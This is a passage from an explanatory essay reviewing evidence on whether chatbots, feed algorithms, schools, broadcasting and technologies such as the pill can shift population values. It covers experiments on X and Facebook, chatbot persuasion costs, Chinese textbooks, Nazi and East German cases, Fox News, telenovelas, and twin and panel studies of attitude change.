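| Guess and colleagues | Facebook's or Instagram's algorithm switched off | 3 months | None detected |
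| Allcott and colleagues | Political adverts removed | 6 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |

The last two rows use a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100.

### Why the feed experiments differ

The results from X and Meta conflict less than they first appear to, because switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes in either case, and only the X experiment tested switching it on.

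Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts users followed while the algorithm was on. X's algorithm showed people more posts by political activists, more conservative posts, and less than half as many posts by news organisations. People who had just been switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then appear even in a chronological feed. Among participants who let the researchers record their feeds, the chronological feeds of those who had been switched to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of those who had not. Someone who has used the algorithm for years may already follow such accounts, and would still follow them after switching it off.

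Another possible explanation is that the quarter of participants who had chosen the chronological feed over X's default algorithmic one react differently from everyone else. The result held when the researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality.

The shift was also limited to attitudes to current issues. Switching the algorithm on raised the share of people who called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points, and lowered the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points. People still identified with the same party and felt much the same about the other side. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly changed, but the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

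The result also doesn't show that anyone chose the direction of the effect. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

Piccardi and colleagues tried to shift people's feelings about the other party in a chosen direction, and those feelings did change. The most likely reason is that they targeted the posts most relevant to those feelings, whereas a switch to chronological order changes many things at once. Guess and colleagues report that on Facebook the switch reduced uncivil content but increased political and untrustworthy content. Those changes might offset each other. Piccardi and colleagues say their effects were about as large as three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. About three quarters of their participants noticed no change in their experience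 of X.

This is the clearest case of quiet steering among these experiments, probably largely because people were exposed to it so often. The extension added about 11 hostile posts to a person's feed each day, while the basic income chatbot raised its subject about twice per person in eight weeks. But the researchers measured feelings towards the other party only during the experiment and the day after it ended, so the effect may have been brief. Changes in anger and sadness appeared in surveys inside the feed but were no longer detectable afterwards.

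The null result on adverts has a more ordinary explanation. Allcott and colleagues found that most presidential adverts went to the party's own supporters, whose views could shift little, and that fundraising adverts were the most common kind. Removing the adverts from one person's Facebook feed also leaves that person exposed to television adverts, news and other voters. All the experiments in the table change what one user sees while the rest of society stays the same, so they can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed at once.

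Even a real effect on users shrinks when averaged over a population that includes non-users. If a fifth of a country's adults were active on X, and switching on the algorithm moved all of them by 0.12 SD, the national average would move by 0.024 SD. Since three quarters of the participants were already using the algorithm in 2023, much of any such shift has probably happened.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

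A political campaign, unlike a platform's owner, has to pay to reach people. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the cost of reaching them with chatbots and with adverts. In their survey experiments, chatbots built on the now old models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos that participants had to watch. Support for letting undocumented immigrants pay state residents' lower college fees rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still up by about 5 points a month later.

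The researchers then tried to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, and divided the cost of each conversation by the lasting effect.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, recruiting with a Meta advert | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert plus a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
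| Chatbot, recruiting on Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The result depends on the third column, the share of each effect assumed to survive in everyday life. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the range was 1 to 60 per cent. The researchers used the lowest figure, 1 per cent, for the adverts, and assumed that the chatbot would keep 100 per cent of its effect. With the median answer, a vote won by advertising would cost about $7, a small fraction of the cost of a vote won by the chatbot. Even if adverts kept only 1 per cent of their effect, the chatbot would lose most or all of its advantage if it kept only half of its own. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, partly because people recruited on Prolific seemed more persuadable or more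 willing to engage than people recruited through Meta.

It is also hard to get many people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering $1, only 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. If it shifted those people by 5 percentage points, the average effect among everyone who saw the advert would be 0.04 points. The researchers estimate that showing the advert to 130 million American adults would win about 57,000 votes. Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and recruiting all of them would win about 5,500 votes.

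These "votes" are changes of opinion about college fees, and a choice between well-known candidates would probably be harder to shift. But newer models are more persuasive than the ones Chen and colleagues tested, which would lower the cost per vote. A company that already runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need to recruit anyone, so its main risk would be losing users who noticed.

### Small effects in close elections, and over time

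Velez and colleagues concede that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If a third of the voters in an electorate of that size used the same chatbot, and it moved 1 per cent of those users from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by about 40,000 votes, or about two thirds of a percentage point.

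The arithmetic is sound, but the 1 per cent figure is doubtful. On the yes-or-no question about basic income, the estimated effect was 1 percentage point, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election than on basic income. Whoever controlled the chatbot would also have to know in advance that the election would be close, and keep the effort secret until it was over.

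Changing the winner is also a much smaller achievement than changing what a population wants. A few hundred votes can replace a government while the distribution of opinion stays almost the same. The close-election argument is therefore a good reason to worry about chatbots in elections, but little reason to think anyone could use chatbots to change a whole population's preferences.

That would require small effects to accumulate. Whether they do depends on how often people encounter the message and how quickly each effect fades. Suppose one brief encounter moves a person by 0.07 SD, roughly the effect on people reached in the basic income experiment, and a third of any movement remains after a month. With one encounter a month, the total would level off at about 0.1 SD (0.07 ÷ (1 − 1/3)). With one a week, about 77 per cent of any movement would remain at the next encounter, and the total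 would level off at about 0.3 SD, nearly the initial effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

That calculation assumes that the tenth encounter with the message has as much effect as the first, and that people hear no opposing arguments in between. The basic income experiment can't test these assumptions because participants encountered the message so rarely. Its weekly surveys showed no clear sign of a growing effect, and the researchers cancelled a planned follow-up survey because the initial effect was so small.

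The X experiment suggests that an effect could last in a different way, through the accounts people start to follow. They see those accounts' posts every day without any further push from the algorithm, so a brief influence can become a habit. No one knows whether opinions would keep moving or settle after the first seven weeks. None of these experiments changed what people saw for longer than three months.

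## What have schools, broadcasting and changed living conditions achieved over decades?

For decades at a time, governments and broadcasters have controlled what millions of people read and watched. Researchers could not randomly assign people to live under communism in East Germany, so in cases like this they look for accidents of timing or place that exposed some people to a message but not others like them. These "natural experiments" are less conclusive than randomised ones, but they cover periods too long for an experimenter to study. Some of the changes found this way were still visible half a century later, whereas the longest follow-up of a persuasive AI conversation covered about ten months.

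### Rewriting the textbooks

The clearest evidence comes from Chinese high schools. Between 2004 and 2010, every province except Shanghai adopted new politics textbooks, which the government had commissioned to change what students believed. As Cantoni, Chen and colleagues report in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), the Ministry of Education wanted students to have "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". In the new books, students read that the government's authority rests on the rule of law, that political participation is orderly only under the Communist Party's leadership, and that markets left alone cause waste and instability. New passages also encouraged ethnic unity and concern for the environment.

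Provinces introduced the new books in different years, so researchers can separate the effect of the books from that of other changes in China. In each province, students who started high school after the changeover used the new books for all three years, while those who had started a year earlier kept the old ones because the college entrance exam tested each group on its own books.

Suppose a province switched in 2008. The gap in attitudes between its 2007 and 2008 entrants reflects the new books and any other differences between students a year apart. Provinces that didn't switch that year show the size of those other differences. If trust in officials rose by 0.20 standard deviations (SD) between the two years in the first province and by 0.05 SD elsewhere, the books account for the remaining 0.15 SD. Economists call this method difference in differences.

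Richer provinces tended to switch first, but the subtraction removes any lasting difference between provinces. To produce a false result, something else would have had to affect one year's entrants but not the year above them, in province after province. Cantoni and colleagues also found almost no drift in attitudes in the years before a switch.

Researchers surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013, one to four years after they had left school. The new textbooks had shifted attitudes by about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on three of the government's five aims. Students who had used them trusted officials more and thought bribery was less common. They rated China as more democratic, but were warier of unrestricted democracy and free markets. Their trust in banks, non-governmental organisations and people in general didn't change, so the textbooks hadn't made them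 more trusting across the board.

The other two aims failed. Students' sense of national and ethnic identity did not change significantly, and their support for protecting the environment, if anything, fell. The researchers suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, which the government also wanted them to value.

The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Students who had used the new books were less likely to have bought stocks or bonds, which fits their greater suspicion of markets. They were no more likely to work with students from ethnic minorities. Their political activity didn't change significantly, but they had few chances to be politically active. Beijing had last held a local election in 2011, before the youngest of them arrived. The researchers estimate from a separate survey that the extra trust in officials would make people 15 to 20 per cent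 less likely to join protests or refuse to pay taxes. That estimate assumes trust itself keeps people from protesting, but the survey shows only a correlation.

About 65 per cent of the students rated their trust in local government at 3 or below on a five-point scale, which suggests that many weren't simply giving the answers they had learned were acceptable. The response rate of 18.6 per cent is a bigger worry. When the researchers surveyed 347 students who hadn't answered the first time, the effects were in the same direction as the original ones on eight of 12 measures. Chance alone would produce at least that many matches about one time in five. The effects on trust and views of markets were similar in size to the original ones, but those on views of democracy and political behaviour were quite different.

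An effect of 0.1 to 0.2 SD is smaller than the immediate effect of one openly persuasive conversation in the basic income experiment (0.36 SD), and it took three years of lessons. But it was still present years later, and an entire province's students had used the books. The study also compared two sets of textbooks that the same party had approved and that shared much of their content, so it measured the effect of a revision and provides little evidence about the total influence of state schooling.

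Students still differed in their views after the revision. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 SD means that a randomly chosen student taught from the new books would hold a more approved view than one taught from the old books about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the revision had no effect.

### Where indoctrination took hold

The Nazi regime used schools far more aggressively. Racial ideology ran through the whole curriculum and filled 45 of the 105 pages in the official handbook for training the Hitler Youth, which young Germans had to join. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in national surveys from 1996 and 2006. They defined committed anti-Semites as respondents who chose 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale for each of three hostile claims, such as that Jews have too much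 influence in the world.

About 10 per cent of Germans born in the 1930s were committed anti-Semites by that definition, compared with 3.6 per cent of everyone else. On a broader measure that averaged seven questions, people born in the 1930s were 0.35 points more anti-Semitic, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. Older Germans are more anti-Semitic in general, so a fairer comparison is with other people born before 1950. This reduces the gap in the share of committed anti-Semites from 5.8 percentage points to 3.9, and the gap in the average score from 0.35 points to 0.20.

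A modest shift in the average can greatly enlarge a tail, as these figures show. If 3.6 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond some extreme point, moving the whole curve 0.3 SD towards that point raises the share to about 6.7 per cent. The German tail grew by more than that, although the comparison is rough because the two measures use different questions. Emptying a tail is harder, since moving the same curve 0.3 SD the other way would still leave about half of the original extremists beyond that point.

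Comparing generations is a weaker method than the Chinese one, because children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and hunger. In districts where anti-Semitic parties had won no votes between 1890 and 1912, the share of committed anti-Semites was about 4 percentage points higher in the 1930s generation than in other generations. Where those parties had averaged 10 per cent of the vote, the estimated difference was about 8 points. This pattern makes wartime hardship a less likely explanation, since it is hard to see why hardship would follow how districts had voted decades earlier. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that indoctrination worked best where it confirmed existing prejudice, much as Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, had argued.

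Their case that schools were the main cause is weaker. They found that the local number of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members did not predict how much anti-Semitism rose, which leaves schools and youth organisations as the most likely cause. But those were much the same everywhere, so there were no differences in schooling to compare. Children born in 1939 were six when the war ended and had hardly been to school, so parents and neighbours may have taught them much of what they believed. One former member of the Hitler Youth recalled that children had no chance "unless our parents were brave enough to resist the tide".

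The campaign also left Germany more divided, because it had the largest effect where people were already the most prejudiced. In the later surveys, 10 per cent of people in Hamburg rejected equal rights for Jews, compared with 48 per cent in Lower Bavaria, though older regional differences account for part of that gap.

### Forty-five years under another system

After the Second World War, East Germans lived under communism until 1990 while West Germans lived in a market economy. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did, even after allowing for differences in economic incentives. The effect was strongest among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. East German preferences were moving towards West German ones, and the researchers calculated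 that the gap would close in one to two generations.

That forecast now looks optimistic. The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, asked people in 1997, 2002 and 2017 who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to say this was wholly or mostly the state's job. The gaps shrank by about 4 to 7 points by 2002, but between 2002 and 2017 only the gap on unemployment shrank significantly. Convergence had nearly stopped. At the 2002 to 2017 pace, East and West Germans would agree about the sick in roughly 2115 and about people who need care in 2225, though these dates only illustrate the pace and are not literal forecasts.

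The gap narrowed after 2002 mostly because younger people replaced older ones. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, it did not shrink significantly after 2002, which is consistent with values mostly settling in early adulthood.

Parents also passed their preferences on. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with at least one East German parent were more likely to hold the state responsible for supporting families and old people, but did not clearly differ on the other three questions. Being born in the East made no detectable difference once the parents' origin was taken into account. The sample had fewer than 900 people, and the two influences are hard to separate because most children born in the East have Eastern parents. Still, young people's answers tended to match their own parents' in both East and West.

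Propaganda may not have been the main cause. Even East Germans who had joined the protests and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 favoured state provision more than West Germans did on four of the five questions. Since these people had helped to bring the regime down, their answers suggest that they had got used to the state providing these things, whatever they thought of the party's slogans.

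East and West Germany already differed before the division, and many people who disliked communism left the East before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. High unemployment after reunification also gave Easterners a reason to want state support, and allowing for regional unemployment reduces the estimated East-West gap in 1997 by about a quarter to a third. The size of communism's effect is therefore uncertain, but these problems don't easily explain why the gap was wider among people who had lived under communism for longer.

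### A news channel and a soap opera

Fox News, the conservative channel that Rupert Murdoch launched in October 1996, had to compete for its audience. By 2000 it was available in about a fifth of American towns. Whether a town got it depended heavily on when the local cable company had signed a deal. AT&T Broadband offered Fox in 32.5 per cent of its towns, and Adelphia in only 7.5 per cent.

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared voting in 9,256 towns. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. The two groups of towns had shown no such difference between earlier elections, before the channel existed. Nationwide, the effect came to about 200,000 votes, probably enough to decide the 2000 election.

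Fox's estimated persuasiveness depends on who counts as a viewer. The channel convinced 3 to 8 per cent of its non-Republican viewers to vote Republican if viewers include anyone who recalled watching in the past week, or 11 to 28 per cent if they include only people whose viewing diaries recorded at least one full half-hour. By the same kind of calculation, the Chinese textbooks persuaded about 8 per cent of the students who would otherwise have disagreed (the median across all questions).

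DellaVigna and Kaplan also found a Republican gain of 0.7 points in Senate elections, most of which Fox hadn't covered directly. They interpret this as a general ideological shift. But Fox also raised turnout, particularly in Democratic districts, and a conservative who votes only because of Fox will probably vote Republican for both president and senator. So some of the gain may have been mobilisation, as with the petitions that AI persuaded people to sign.

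The effect did not fade as viewers learned about the channel's bias. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed its approximate size in 2000 with new data, and found that it grew until 2008 as Fox gained viewers and became more conservative. They also calculated that Fox would have attracted the largest audience with a much more centrist slant. If they are right, whoever set the channel's direction either accepted a smaller audience deliberately or misjudged the market. Other channels' slants also changed, and the gap between cable channels widened. Cable news could account for a rise in polarisation about as large as the one in the American population over the same period.

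Brazil's telenovelas faced much less competition. Rede Globo, which had a virtual monopoly on making them, began broadcasting in 1965 and gradually spread across the country. The average number of children per woman fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.9 in 1991, although the government never adopted a policy to reduce births. In *Soap Operas and Fertility*, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) examined 115 of Globo's telenovelas and found that 72 per cent of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21 per cent had one.

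The researchers then compared births before and after Globo's signal reached each area. In the 2012 version of the study, the signal lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5 per cent. That is about the same effect as 1.6 extra years of education, and could account for about 7 per cent of the fall in fertility, according to passages quoted in Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012).

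Two further findings suggest that the stories mattered, not just having a television. Parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name children after characters in that year's telenovelas. The arrival of a rival network, which imported its programmes from Mexico and the United States, had no significant effect on births. Fertility fell only after Globo arrived, which makes it less likely that the network simply expanded into areas where families were already shrinking.

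The effect was strongest among poorer women and absent among women under 25. Women seem to have stopped having children earlier rather than started later. The census recorded births, not attitudes, so it can't show whether viewers came to want smaller families or already wanted them and realized they could have them.

Neither the military government nor Globo's writers seems to have set out to lower the birth rate by any particular amount. The government promoted Globo and built its audience in order to unite the country and control political information, and was more interested in populating remote areas than in family planning. The writers chose much of the message. Several of them were in political trouble with the government and used their plots to promote ideas such as women's independence.

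### Changing the costs instead of the message

A technology can also change values without carrying any message, by changing the practical consequences of living in a certain way. Where sex often leads to pregnancy, a rule against sex before marriage protects women from a serious practical risk as well as expressing a moral ideal. The contraceptive pill reduced that risk and gave women direct and fairly private control over it. As more people could break the rule with little risk of pregnancy, one of the main practical reasons for defending it weakened.

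Nickel (2025) argues in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* that the contraceptive pill changed different groups in different ways, so the familiar story that whole societies moved from valuing chastity to valuing sexual freedom is too simple. Many American evangelicals and African Americans did not make that transition. Black Americans had only recently, and precariously, gained control over their own reproduction after slavery. For them, the pill arrived alongside forced sterilisation, and both contributed to stigmatising Black people for having children.

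Nickel offers this as a philosophical model with historical examples and acknowledges that his categories still need empirical testing. Besides the pill, women's work in wartime and the declining authority of religion were also changing sexual norms, and the examples don't show how much each contributed.

A government can license, subsidise or ban a contraceptive, so it could have tried to change sexual norms that way. It could also have predicted the first effect, that sex would carry less risk. But to predict the moral consequences, it would have needed to know how each group's history would affect its response. Brazil's government couldn't even control which contraceptives people chose. In the late 1960s it warned the public about the dangers of the pill, and La Ferrara and colleagues list those warnings among the reasons so many Brazilian women came to prefer sterilisation.

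### What the largest effects had in common

| Case | Control of the message | Main audience | Exposure | Disagreement that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese textbooks | One set of books for almost every province | High-school students | 3 years | Students gave every answer from complete distrust to complete trust in officials |
| Nazi Germany | State control of schools, youth groups and media | Children | Up to 12 years | By 1996 and 2006, about 90 per cent of the 1930s generation were not committed anti-Semites |
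| East Germany | One-party state | Everyone | Up to 45 years | In 2017, 52 per cent did not consider supporting families mainly the state's job |
| Fox News | One channel among many | Adults, with an average age of about 50 | Up to 4 years by 2000 | 72 to 97 per cent of non-Republican viewers remained unpersuaded |
| Telenovelas | Near-monopoly on production | Viewers of all social classes | Years to decades | Not measured |

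Control of the message probably matters a great deal. Fox's effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels, and a state that writes the textbooks faces far less competition. Schools also avoid the exposure problem that limited the basic income chatbot. Chinese students had to study the politics textbooks because the college entrance exam covered them, but a chatbot company has no similar way to keep its users from leaving.

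The evidence for targeting the young is mixed. The Chinese and Nazi campaigns were aimed at young people, but in East Germany the gap was widest among the oldest, some of whom had grown up before communism. Length of exposure fits that pattern better than early exposure does, but the two are hard to separate because a regime that lasts for decades also educates every child born under it.

Campaigns also work better when they push people in a direction they already lean. The Nazis gained most where anti-Semitism was already strong, while the Chinese government failed to make students care more about the environment, possibly because the students thought this would slow economic growth. Some campaigns backfire. Cantoni and colleagues cite evidence that this happened when American governments tried to assimilate German immigrants in the early twentieth century. Failed campaigns may be under-represented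 in the research, since a campaign that changed nothing leaves less to study.

Even the campaigns that shifted average views did not produce agreement. Germany is the clearest example. Two governments each spent four decades shaping the half of the country they controlled, and this left reunified Germany with a new disagreement between East and West, which people born after the Wall fell have partly inherited.

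## Why do people's values differ, and why do the differences last?

East Germans lived for decades under one government, with the same textbooks and official broadcasts, and still disagreed. They had different genes, parents, friends and experiences, and each of these can affect how a person responds to a message. Some of these influences make a view hard to change at all, while others let a population's average view change a lot but prevent everyone from coming to agree.

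### What twin studies measure

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings but identical twins agree more about politics, the extra agreement must come from their extra shared genes. *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (Alford, Funk and Hibbing, 2005), an early political science study of the subject, applied this reasoning to a large sample of American twins.

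*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites earlier twin research on right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for collective security, obedience and established customs. After correction for measurement error, the correlation between twins was 0.88 for identical pairs and 0.60 for fraternal pairs. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The gap of 0.28 therefore reflects half the effect of genes, and doubling it attributes 56 per cent of the differences between people to genes. The rest of the resemblance between identical twins (0.88 − 0.56 = 0.32) comes from surroundings the twins share. The remaining 12 per cent of the differences comes from experiences that only one twin had.

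An international team that included the political scientist Robert Klemmensen pooled data on more than 12,000 pairs of twins from Australia, Denmark, Hungary, Sweden and the United States, according to ScienceNordic's *Political colour is half genetic*. *Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) reports that, on average in that study, genes accounted for 40 per cent of the variance in political ideology, the environment twins share for 18 per cent, and everything else, including measurement error, for 42 per cent.

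These percentages describe differences within a population, so they don't mean that 40 per cent of any one person's politics is genetic. There is also no known gene for conservatism. The same team searched the genome and found no single variant with a statistically reliable link to ideology. Genes probably influence politics indirectly, through broader traits. For example, *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* (Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) found that political dispositions in Norwegian twins share genetic influences with trust and altruism.

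### Are identical twins' surroundings more alike?

Twin studies assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in ways that affect their politics (the "equal environments" assumption). Critics doubt this because parents may treat identical twins more similarly, and the twins may spend more time together and talk each other into the same opinions. Researchers would then mistake some of the effect of shared experience for an effect of genes.

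Recent evidence from labor economics makes this worry more serious. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) used data on American twins to study earnings, including the part that depends on which firm a person works for. That part appeared substantially heritable, but much less so once they left out twins who worked at the same firm. Some twins had presumably followed each other into a job, and people can adopt a twin's political opinions at least as easily.

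Researchers have offered several replies. One study of twins who grew up apart, cited by Schwabe and colleagues, estimated the heritability of conservatism at 56 per cent, although such twins are rare and may not be typical. Other researchers have included parents and non-twin siblings in their comparisons. The political scientist Peter Hatemi concluded that the evidence makes it "increasingly difficult to deny" that genes affect political attitudes, "however indirectly".

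Kandler and colleagues took this approach with 1,440 German families. Fraternal twins tended to resemble each other more than they resembled their other siblings, although the genetic relationship is the same. This suggests that growing up as a twin itself has an influence. The researchers still found that genes mattered after accounting for this influence, but they assumed that the influence is equally strong in identical and fraternal twins, which is the assumption critics dispute.

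Comparing siblings' DNA avoids the assumption, because chance decides which of their parents' genes each sibling inherits. In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) calculated scores from many genetic variants associated with test performance and schooling. The scores predicted differences in social attitudes between siblings. This is good evidence that genes have some effect, but not that the effect is as large as 40 per cent. According to *Personality Genomics*, the common variants that researchers can measure account for only about 5 to 15 per cent of differences in personality. Twin studies usually give much higher figures, and nobody knows how much of the gap comes from rare variants and how much from flaws in the twin method.

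Some errors also make the estimates of genetic influence too low. People tend to marry those who share their politics, and Kandler and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.58 between partners' political values. Fraternal twins with like-minded parents share more than half of the relevant genes, so the usual calculation understates the influence of genes and overstates that of surroundings. Because there are errors in both directions, 40 per cent is a rough figure that could be too high or too low.

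### Why the average can still move

The average of a highly heritable trait can still change, as height shows. In well-fed populations, genes account for roughly 80 per cent of the differences in height between people. Yet South Korean women born in the 1990s are about 20 centimetres taller, on average, than those born a century earlier. The population's genes hardly changed in that time, but its food and health improved. If better food adds the same amount to everyone's height, the average rises while the differences between people stay the same, and so does heritability.

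Heredity makes uniformity harder to achieve. Suppose the pooled twin figures are right, and a government gives all pairs of twins the same shared surroundings, which removes 18 per cent of the variance. The standard deviation (SD) would fall by only about 9 per cent, because it is the square root of the variance. If the government could also equalise every friendship, job and chance event, the genetic 40 per cent of the variance would remain, and the SD would still be about 63 per cent of its original size.

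That calculation assumes that genes would have the same effect in the new surroundings, which they might not. Kandler and colleagues give the example of conservative young adults who choose news sources and friends that affirm their leanings. In a country with only one newspaper, they could still choose their friends but not their newspaper, so genes would have less influence on opinions through such choices. In earlier research that Schwabe and colleagues describe, genetic influences on conservatism appeared only after about age 20, when many people leave home and have more of these choices. But Kandler and colleagues found no significant increase in genetic influence across twins aged about 15, 21 and 27, so the explanation remains uncertain.

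### Family and experience

Adopted children don't inherit genes from the parents who raise them, so studying them helps separate the effects of upbringing from those of genes. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* reports on 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. On most of seven measures of political attitudes, mothers and fathers had each influenced their children both genetically and in other ways. Parents' influence can therefore last into adulthood, which is consistent with East German parents passing on their views about the state's responsibilities.

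Genes seem to affect people's initial views more than how those views change. *Genetic and environmental influences on the stability of political attitudes* (Rasmussen, Weinschenk and colleagues) followed Danish twins for ten years and found that both genes and environment helped keep their views stable. *Twin study sheds light on what influences shifts in political ideology* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the researchers found no sign of a genetic influence on the changes that did occur. Views on social issues such as crime and homosexuality changed mainly because of experiences the twins shared, while views on economic issues also changed because of individual experiences, which might include losing a job.

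People with more education are less authoritarian on average. Education may change people, but those who stay in it may also have been different to begin with. Eftedal, Kleppesto and colleagues (2026) examined this among 1,284 Norwegian twins in *The relationship between educational attainment and Right-Wing Authoritarianism*. According to PsyPost's *Twin study untangles the links between higher education and authoritarian attitudes*, genes and upbringing explained most of the link, but education still seemed to make some difference.

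### How often adults change their minds for good

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how a person answers the same survey question year after year:

- Active updating: answer now = previous answer + new influences
- Settled dispositions: answer now = fixed baseline + passing influences

In the first model, a change carries forward into later answers. In the second, people drift away from their baseline and come back.

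Researchers can distinguish updated views from settled dispositions by asking the same people three times. Suppose a woman opposes a policy in 2006 and supports it in 2008. If she has updated her view, her 2008 answer will predict her 2010 answer better than her 2006 answer does. If she has a settled disposition, both answers will predict it equally well, because either could have been a temporary departure from her usual view.

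Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 questions in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that interviewed the same adults three times over four years. Answers to about 40 per cent of the questions showed no evidence of lasting change, and answers to most of the others showed only a little. On most questions, they estimate that less than 1 per cent of people made a lasting change to their answer in two years.

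One of Kiley and Vaisey's examples is a survey question, asked three times, about whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 gave a different answer the second time. If all 257 had merely wavered, about half, or 129, would have repeated the new answer the third time, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the extra 18 people as the evidence of lasting change. The true number is probably about twice as many, because some of the people who had changed their minds for good are among the 129. If 37 people had changed for good and half of the other 220 repeated their new answer by chance, the total would be 147. Even so, 37 people is less than 2 per cent of the sample.

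Small rates of change can add up. If a random 2 per cent of adults made a lasting change every two years, about a third would have done so at least once after 40 years. These changes would go in both directions, so they might not shift the average.

A follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), split the same data into 536 sets and used a different statistical method. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of the sets and the updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. Only three questions fitted the updating model better every time they could be tested: whether people read a newspaper, went to bars or had a gun at home, where it stays until someone gets rid of it.

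The 2020 method compares people with one another, so it cannot detect a change that moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount. This matters for steering because a technology could shift a whole population in that way. The follow-up partly addresses this limitation. A model in which neither individuals nor the average changed fitted 83 per cent of the data sets acceptably, so large shifts of this kind were uncommon, at least over four years.

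But four years may be too short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six longer-running panels and points to growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major transitions in people's lives. Kiley and Vaisey themselves suggest that having children may change people's views about families. On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, they found lasting change only among people aged 30 or under, but on most of the questions with any lasting change, they found no consistent difference between age groups.

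If adults rarely change their views permanently, public opinion must change mainly as older people die and younger people with different views replace them. Researchers call this cohort replacement. It would explain why governments have put so much effort into schools.

### The hardest counterexample

Attitudes to same-sex relationships have changed too quickly for generational replacement alone to explain. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) reports that Canadians' average rating of homosexuality as justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between 2000 and 2020, on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 20 years, younger people replace roughly a third of the adult population. If nobody else had changed, the newcomers would have had to score 0.75 higher on average than the people they replaced. That gap would cover three quarters of the scale, so many adults must have changed their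 minds.

Kiley and Vaisey examined six questions about gay rights in the American surveys, and on all six they found lasting change in individuals' opinions between 2006 and 2014. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted considerably over those years, but mostly because younger cohorts replaced older ones. A general liberal trend therefore can't explain why so many individuals changed their minds about gay marriage in particular.

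Kiley and Vaisey explain this by the issue's unusual prominence and by changes in political leaders' positions. President Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed gay marriage, and some Republican leaders followed. But politicians also respond to voters, and surveys two years apart can't show which group changed its views first. Many people probably also learned in those years that a friend or relative was gay, an influence that no party or broadcaster controlled.

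It is less clear whether a broad value changed or only one set of attitudes. Most questions about race and gender showed no lasting individual change, which counts against a broad shift, but several questions about abortion and sex outside marriage did show some.

This case shows that adults' moral attitudes can change quickly and lastingly. It is weaker evidence that anyone can produce such a change deliberately. Campaigners chose the direction of the change and surely contributed to it, but they didn't control the message, and many earlier campaigns for the same cause had changed opinion far less. Attitudes also didn't change equally everywhere. In Hong Kong, the average rating rose from 0.29 to 0.44 over roughly the same period, so its gap with Canada grew by half.

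### How groups hold views in place

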